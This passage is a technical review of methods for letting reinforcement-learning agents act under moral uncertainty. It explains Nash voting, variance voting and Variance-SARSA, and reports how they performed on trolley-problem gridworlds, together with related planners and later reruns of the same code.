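$$V_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\right]}$$

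The policy is to take the action with the highest credence-weighted vote:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i C_i\,V_i(s,a)$$

To calculate $\sigma_i$, the agent first averages the squared distances over the available actions in each state, which gives the variance there. It then averages these variances over *S*, the states it meets while following its current policy, and takes the square root. A theory's votes are therefore larger when its scores for the available actions differ more than they usually do. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.2 and a σ of 2 gives doing nothing a score of 1 and switching a score of −2. Its votes are +0.75 for doing nothing and −0.75 for switching. A second theory, with a credence of 0.8 and a σ of 1, gives them scores of 0 and 1, so its votes are −0.5 and +0.5. When the votes are weighted by credence and added, switching wins with a total of 0.25, against −0.25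 for doing nothing.

Bogosian's framework did not specify which actions belong in the "general set" used to measure a theory's spread. Ecoffet and Lehman measure the spread over the situations the agent actually encounters.

The rule follows from Nash voting if votes must be honest, meaning that each theory's votes are its Q-values multiplied by a positive number $\alpha_i$ and shifted by a constant. Votes have a quadratic cost, and every theory must meet the same average spending target over an unlimited number of steps and episodes. In outline, adding the same constant to all of a theory's votes doesn't change which action wins, but it does change the cost, which is lowest when the votes are centred on zero. The votes are then $\alpha_i(Q_i-\mu_i)$, with an average cost of $\alpha_i^2\sigma_i^2$. A larger $\alpha_i$ gives the theory more influence, so the best $\alpha_i$ uses the full allowance,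 and setting the average cost to 1 gives $\alpha_i = 1/\sigma_i$.

Besides the quadratic cost, the proof assumes a fixed sequence of states. This is a substantial simplification, because a real agent's votes help determine which states come next. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper, independently supports the choice of variance over other measures of spread. It argues that normalizing variance is the most plausible way to give theories "equal say".

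Since $\mu_i$ is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, and the agent in effect maximizes $\sum_i C_i Q_i/\sigma_i$. Variance voting is thus a form of MEC that scales each theory's values by $1/\sigma_i$, a factor that comes from the agent's experience. Two robots with identical credences, one in a hospital and one in a warehouse, could therefore weigh the same lie against the same injury differently.

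A fixed exchange rate does have advantages. Ecoffet and Lehman note that maximizing a weighted sum leads to Pareto-optimal policies, meaning no other policy is better for one theory without being worse for another. An agent that uses one σ per theory for all its decisions should also avoid the self-defeating series of choices that Gustafsson warned of, which can arise when the agent rescales each decision separately.

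It is difficult to get σ to converge, because σ and the policy depend on each other. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which it never does. Two theories with equal credence prefer opposite options in a first choice, each by 100 points, and each option leads to a different second choice. If the agent takes the first option, the second choice matters slightly more to Theory 2, so its average variance is 1,300, against 1,252 for Theory 1. Theory 1's scores are then divided by a smaller number, so Theory 1 narrowly wins the vote and the agent switches to the other option. There the positions are reversed, and the agent switches back. An agent that always picks the top-scoring action will repeat this cycle forever. An agent that took each option half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest an algorithm, Variance-PG, that they expect could learn to do so.

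### The guard and the large man

The most familiar method of learning the Q-values fails here. Ecoffet and Lehman show why with the guard trolley problem. A guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man onto the track. Under deontology, the lie scores −0.5 and the push −4. Under utilitarianism, the lie scores 0 and the push −1, because one person comes to harm.

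Under ordinary Q-learning, the agent updates a theory's score for an action by adding the immediate choice-worthiness to the theory's best available score in the next state. This assumes that the theory's preferred action will be taken at the next step, a mistake researchers call the illusion of control. With ten people on the track, utilitarianism's Q-value is −1 for lying, as if the push were certain to follow, and −10 for not lying. Utilitarianism therefore votes strongly for lying and deontology votes only weakly against it, so the agent lies. At the next step deontology has much more at stake, and it outvotes utilitarianism unless the agent's credence in utilitarianism is high. The agent then doesn't push, so the trolley hits ten people and the lie achieves nothing.

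The remedy is an update in the style of SARSA, a learning method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It moves the theory's score towards

$$y_i = W_i(s,a) + \gamma_i\,Q_i(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent really takes in the next state, whichever theory favours it. (During training this is sometimes a random action, so that the agent explores, but the randomness fades to zero by the end.) If the agent isn't going to push, the Q-values for the first decision become:

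| Theory and method | Lie | Don't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, Q-learning | −1 | −10 |
| Utilitarianism, SARSA | −10 | −10 |
| Deontology, either method | −0.5 | 0 |

Under utilitarianism there is now no reason to lie, and under deontology there is a small reason not to, so the agent tells the truth. When the credence in utilitarianism is high enough for pushing to win the vote, the agent lies and then pushes. Ecoffet and Lehman call the combination of variance voting and this update Variance-SARSA. In their experiment, the agent trained with Variance-SARSA lied without pushing only in rare cases near the boundary between the two outcomes, which they attribute to imperfect training. The agent trained with Q-learning did so over a wide range of credences.

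The idea comes from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), which describes an agent made of subagents with separate reward functions. A central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum of the subagents' Q-values. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent reaches the best overall policy if each subagent learns by SARSA, but not if each learns by Q-learning. Their result applies to a plain sum, whereas the weights in variance voting shift as the policy changes, so Variance-SARSA can keep cycling between policies.

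### Changing the credences after training

A designer may revise a credence after the agent is in use, and training a new agent each time would be expensive. The Q-values also depend on the credences, which determine the agent's later actions. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore make the credences an input to the functions that estimate the Q-values. Each training episode starts with a new, random set of credences, so the agent trains under many combinations of them. A second model learns to predict each theory's average variance from the credences, because the variance also changes with the policy. After training, the designer can change the agent's behaviour immediately by entering new credences, but the agent never revises them itself. A theory that was absent from training would still need its own scores and further training.

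### Would a lottery be simpler?

A program could avoid budgets and variances by picking a theory at random at each step, with probability equal to the theory's credence, and doing what that theory prefers. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem gives a reason to consider this. Under the theorem, dictatorship is the only voting rule without randomness that both respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option nobody picks leaves the choice among the others unchanged.

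Ecoffet and Lehman give two reasons against the lottery. Suppose three actions score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory, and 100, 99 and 0 under another. The middle action is nearly the best under both theories, but the lottery never selects it because it is the best under neither. More elaborate lotteries can fix that problem but not the second, which comes from drawing repeatedly. Suppose a button would shut down the internet forever. Pressing it is abhorrent under theories with 99.9 per cent of the credence, but right under a theory with the remaining 0.1 per cent. With a one in a thousand chance of pressing the button at each step, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand steps, and in the long run it is certain to. Drawing only once, before deployment, would help with a single agent, but many teams may deploy many agents, and every update of the credences would seem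 to require another draw.

A well-known philosophical proposal avoids this defect. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the button stays unpressed.

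The fiction that a lottery decides the vote gives majorities a reason to negotiate. Under majority voting, a bloc with 51 per cent of the delegates could ignore everyone else, but in a lottery it would expect to lose nearly half the time. In the example with scores of 0, 99 and 100, two equal blocs that each voted for their favourite would expect 50 points, so both do better by agreeing on the middle action. The fiction also gives the enemies of the internet some leverage, because the other delegates believe there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and so have a reason to offer them concessions elsewhere.

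For a machine that acts in small steps, the parliament has a serious weakness, which Newberry and Ord acknowledge. If it meets separately for each decision, it can approve a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series, because delegates can't concede a minor matter now in return for winning a major one later. If it settles all the decisions together, the problem becomes intractable. Newberry and Ord also leave the bargaining to the reader's judgement, so a programmer would have to invent a bargaining procedure, whereas Nash voting specifies one.

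### Planning without credences

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step setting but drops both credences and a common numerical format. In its multi-moral Markov decision process, the agent can track amounts of well-being for utilitarianism and, for a ban on stealing, only whether it has broken the ban. The people responsible for the agent rank the theories, with ties allowed. The agent works out a policy in advance from a model of what each action may lead to, rather than learning by trial and error.

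First, a search algorithm finds the policies that no other policy beats on one moral consideration without doing worse on another. The machine then compares these by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that judges a decision by imagining how it would look afterwards. For example, a company might choose between making a beauty product and researching a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it may later regret having missed the chance to save people. If it researches the drug and fails, it has no such regret, because it knowingly accepted a reasonable risk.

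The program counts an outcome of policy A as an objection to an outcome of policy B if some theory prefers A's outcome and also preferred A's prospects beforehand. It drops the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours B. For each policy, the program multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the policy with the lowest total.

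Kolker and colleagues tested this on a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal is likely to die without it, and Carla faces a smaller risk if he takes hers. When the theories about Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the program chose stealing, with a total of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the total to 0.237 but didn't change the choice. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, the program had Hal stay at home, because no benefit to him could justify any risk to her.

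That last result shows a drawback of replacing credences with ranks. A designer who is 60 per cent confident in one theory and 40 per cent in another must either treat them as equals or give the first absolute priority. Counting objections also brings back the problem that led Ecoffet and Lehman to scale votes instead of budgets. If a designer lists two nearly identical versions of a theory, that theory's objections count twice.

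The insulin problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the program solved each version in under a tenth of a second. But the program compares the histories of every surviving policy, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the program for small problems that need closer ethical scrutiny.

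## Testing the trained agents on trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman tested their agents on four small boards based on the trolley problem. On each board, the trolley moves one square to the right each time step. The agent can only move up, down, left or right, so it switches the trolley's track by standing on a particular square when the trolley reaches the fork. One board is the guard problem. The other three, called classic, double and doomsday, each test one property of a voting method.

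The number of people on the main track, *X*, was drawn at random between 1 and 10 for each training episode and did not have to be whole. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, for 10 million time steps. To draw a decision map, they ran the trained agent through one episode for every combination of 300 credence splits and 300 values of *X*, and recorded what it did. Each map therefore has 90,000 points, but they all come from a single trained agent, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. Each run took less than a day on one processor, so a few repeats would have taken little computing time.

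The theories score the outcomes as follows:

| Board | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch (hits 1) | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing (hits *X*) | −*X* | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Switch (hits 2) | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing (hits *X*) | −*X* | 0 |
| Doomsday | Switch (hits 1) | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing (hits *X*) | −*X* | 0 |
| | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

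### Responding to the stakes

On the classic board, utilitarianism should have more influence as *X*, the number of people on the main track, grows. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes sensitivity. With one person on each track, utilitarianism favors neither choice, so any credence in deontology should be enough to make the agent leave the switch alone. When *X* is very large, even a small credence in utilitarianism should be enough to make it divert the trolley.

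Under Nash voting, the agent followed the theory with more credence at every value of *X*. The episode has only one decision, so each learner spends its whole voting budget on its preferred action, whether it stands to gain nine points or a tenth of a point.

The agent did somewhat better when an episode contained two trolley problems and the learners had one budget of votes for both. The program drew a new *X* for the second problem, so the learners didn't know how much would be at stake there. They had reason to save votes for the second problem if few people were on the track in the first, so the agent's first decision began to depend on *X*.

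Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single decision. A simplified version, which is not the experiment itself, shows how. Suppose the agent makes one choice between switching and doing nothing, and *X* is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10. Deontology's two scores are always 1 apart, so each lies half a point from their average and σ is 0.5. Utilitarianism's scores are *X* − 1 apart. The average of (*X* − 1)² over the range is 27, which gives a variance of 27/4 and a σ of about 2.6. If *d* is the credence in deontology, the agent switches when

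$$\frac{(1-d)(X-1)}{2.6} > \frac{d}{0.5}, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{X-1}{X-1+5.2}$$

The limit on *d* is 16 per cent with two people on the track, 43 per cent with five and 63 per cent with ten.

This works only because σ is an average over episodes with different values of *X*. If the agent normalized each two-option choice separately, the stakes would no longer affect its decision, which is the problem Bogosian's "general set" of actions was meant to solve.

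A drawback of the averaging is that the range of accidents in training determines what counts as a serious one. If *X* ran from 1 to 100, the 5.2 in the formula would become 57. With ten people on the track, the agent would switch only if its credence in deontology was below 14 per cent. With a hundred people, the limit would be 63 per cent, the same as for ten people under the original range. A programmer who added a few large disasters to the simulator, perhaps to make the agent more careful, would make it less willing to switch to save ten people.

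### Settling for second best

On the double board, utilitarianism favours pushing the large man whenever *X* is above 1, and deontology always favours doing nothing. Switching is the middle option. It is second best under deontology, and also under utilitarianism when *X* is above 2. An agent with similar credences in the two theories should sometimes switch.

Under Nash voting, the agent never switched, apart from minor artifacts in the map. A theory with 51 per cent of the credence got what it favoured. To test whether tactical voting was partly responsible, Ecoffet and Lehman made the opponent unpredictable. During training, the program assigned each learner at random to utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered deontology" that scores pushing −1, switching −4 and doing nothing 0. Each learner had access to its own theory but not its opponent's. When utilitarianism then faced ordinary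 deontology in the test, the agent sometimes switched. This supports the explanation, but the method is an odd remedy for a real agent because it depends on training against a moral theory that nobody is meant to hold.

Variance voting found the compromise without help. In a one-decision version of this board, σ is about 2.29 for utilitarianism and 1.70 for deontology. With equal credences and ten people on the track, the total for switching is

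$$0.5 \times \frac{-2}{2.29} + 0.5 \times \frac{-1}{1.70} = -0.73$$

against −1.40 for pushing and −2.19 for doing nothing. (These totals leave out the subtraction of each theory's average, which doesn't affect the choice.) Switching wins whenever the credence in deontology is between about 20 and 86 per cent. With three people on the track, the range shrinks to between 20 and 43 per cent. The map from the real experiment has the same general shape: the agent switches when the credences are fairly close, and does so more readily as *X* rises.

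### An option that no theory favours

On the doomsday board, the agent can also trigger an event that harms a large number of people. Both theories rank this option last, and the agent never chose it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that such an option not affect the choice between switching and doing nothing. With variance voting, however, the agent did nothing in many cases where it would have switched on the classic board.

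Dividing by σ causes this. In the one-decision version, adding doomsday raises utilitarianism's σ about 54-fold, from 2.6 to about 140, and deontology's 9-fold, from 0.5 to 4.5. Utilitarianism's preference for saving the people on the track therefore shrinks much more than deontology's preference for leaving the switch alone, and the 5.2 in the formula becomes 31.

| People on the main track | Switches below this credence in deontology | The same, with doomsday available |
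|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 3% |
| 4 | 37% | 9% |
| 7 | 54% | 16% |
| 10 | 63% | 22% |

Even the direction of the effect depends on the score deontology gives doomsday, which hardly seems to matter because the agent never chooses that option. If the score were −100 instead of −10, the limit for ten people would be about 75 per cent, and adding doomsday would make the agent more willing to switch than it was on the classic board. This is a serious defect for a machine outside the laboratory, where some disastrous action is nearly always available. A car, for example, can swerve into a crowd at almost any moment.

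The obvious fix is to delete any option that every theory ranks below another before calculating σ. This works on this board, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it fails if the agent has even a small credence in a third theory that favours doomsday. Doomsday is then no longer ranked below another option by every theory, so it stays in the calculation and the distortion returns. They also suggest, but did not try, counting only the actions that the current policy takes. It isn't clear how this would work for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because a single score has no spread.

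Nash voting passed the test, but that is weak evidence in its favour. When two theories vote on a single decision, it picks the first choice of the theory with more credence, so adding an option can't change the result unless that theory ranks the new option first.

### What Arrow's theorem explains

In their conference slides, Ecoffet and Lehman report that Nash voting passes one of the three tests and variance voting passes two. They relate this to Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that combine rankings of three or more options. Without randomness, only a dictatorship can satisfy both independence and the Pareto condition, which means the agent never chooses B if every theory prefers A to B.

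Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition once training has converged. The agent multiplies each theory's scores by a positive number and then adds them. If A scores at least as high as B under every theory and higher under at least one, A therefore has the higher total, and the agent can't choose B. Variance voting is also not a dictatorship, so it must violate independence somewhere, as it does on the doomsday board.

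The proof assumes that a theory has the same credence for every action. Szabo and Modgil drop that assumption by adjusting credences to the context, so their robot can reject an option that all its theories prefer.

Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence and violates the Pareto condition. Their reasons are that Nash equilibria can leave every player worse off than necessary and that Nash voting did better on the doomsday board. The second reason is weak because, in the single-decision tests, Nash voting acted as a dictatorship of the more credible theory at any given credence split, and Arrow's theorem allows a dictatorship to satisfy both conditions. A real test would need longer episodes. A version of Nash voting with quadratic costs came closest to a Pareto failure on the guard board, where it lied to the guard without pushing the man, which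 serves neither theory. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this result to unstable training.

The theorem explains less of the pattern than it may seem to. Stakes sensitivity and compromise are not among its conditions, so it doesn't imply that a method must lack them. MEC satisfies both conditions without being a dictatorship, because an action's total depends only on that action's own scores. The theorem doesn't rule this out because MEC assumes a common scale, which is more information than rankings contain. The conflict on the doomsday board therefore comes from treating the theories as incomparable. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that a common scale might be difficult but not impossible to find, and suggest looking for one by asking human experts to score actions or to say what an uncertain agent should do.

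### Unstable training

In several experiments the decision map never settled during training. Ecoffet and Lehman drew a map every 500,000 steps, or 20 per run, and normally published the last one. In the unstable cases they chose the map they subjectively judged to best represent the equilibrium, and put all 20 in the appendix.

This affects some results much more than others. The maps that show Nash voting's basic failures come from stable runs, as do all the variance voting maps for the three boards above. The two maps that show Nash voting doing better come from unstable runs. In the map for two problems with a shared budget, the agent became partly sensitive to the stakes, and in the map for unpredictable opponents, it sometimes compromised. Both improvements have a plausible explanation, but the evidence for each is a single run and a map picked by eye. When Ecoffet and Lehman combined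 the double board with a shared budget for two problems, training was completely unstable, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

Variance voting was unstable only on the guard board, where the map oscillated around an equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman think that lowering the learning rate during training might fix this. The σ values used in variance voting converged in every experiment, but their example of an agent that switches back and forth forever shows that convergence isn't guaranteed.

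In that example, a tiny margin reverses the decision. The votes for the two options in the first choice total 0.013 and −0.013. The scores in that choice are 100 apart, compared with 4 under one theory and 20 under the other in the second choice.

The proposed remedy, Variance-PG, would learn a probability for each action and adjust it according to the votes, but Ecoffet and Lehman did not test it. Even if it converged, some designers would reject the resulting randomized policy. Kolker and colleagues exclude such policies from their own planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision.

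### Later runs of the same code

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these tests or a version at a much larger scale. Two later projects at Texas State University reused the code, which is public.

In the first, Jasti, Griffith and Rathore, in *Eclectic Ethical Decision Making For Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the original credences are random and replace them with credences that they compute from the theories' scores. The objection misreads the method, which draws credences at random only during training. But Jasti and colleagues also ran the original agents for comparison, and their maps look very different from those of 2021:

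| Board and method | Original result | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Classic, Nash | The theory with more credence wins at any *X* | Switches below 20% credence in deontology at *X* = 1, rising to 50% at *X* = 10 |
| Classic, variance | Switches more as *X* rises | Switches below about 50% at any *X* |
| Double, Nash | Never switches, apart from artifacts | Switches over a wide range |
| Doomsday, Nash | Doomsday has no effect | Always switches |
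| Doomsday, variance | Switches much less than on the classic board | Switches up to about 95% |

In the rerun, the two methods' results on the classic board are swapped. Jasti and colleagues don't discuss the differences. There is good reason to distrust the rerun, because on the doomsday board its Nash voting agent switches even with a credence of 100 per cent in deontology, which scores switching −1 and doing nothing 0. No sensible voting method should choose an action that the only theory with any credence ranks below another. Incomplete training or a plotting error seems a more likely explanation than a real property of Nash voting. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against the original maps, though it suggests that reproducing them takes more than downloading the code.

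With the computed credences, the agent mostly ignored the number of people on the track and the credence shown on the map. Jasti and colleagues consider this an improvement because the agent usually saved more people, which is the utilitarian standard of success. They also consider Nash voting generally better than variance voting.

Two members of the first project also worked on the second, which reached the opposite conclusion. In *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues add a third theory, justice, which considers whether people are crossing the road legally. On one new board the person on the side track is crossing illegally, and on another there is an animal instead of a person. The choices made by Nash voting again did not change with the number of people at risk, while those made by variance voting did, so Pradhan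 and colleagues recommend variance voting.

This agrees with the 2021 result on stakes, but it is a modest extension that uses the same kind of grid and code from the same source. It also changes deontology's score for doomsday from −10 to −100. In the one-decision version, that change moves the limit from 22 to 75 per cent, so a designer can't directly compare doomsday results from the two sets of scores.

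The lack of replications is typical of the field. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and found that research teams shared very few test settings. Most teams compared their agents with ones that had no ethical component, rather than with agents built on a rival method. The only family of tests that gained much use involved sharing resources fairly among several agents.

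Ecoffet and Lehman suggested testing at a larger scale by adding scores to existing video games for the welfare and rights of characters the player doesn't control. That would require software that can recognize morally relevant events, such as an injury or a broken promise, whereas on the trolley boards the programmer writes every score by hand. Pradhan and colleagues plan to move to a three-dimensional simulation.
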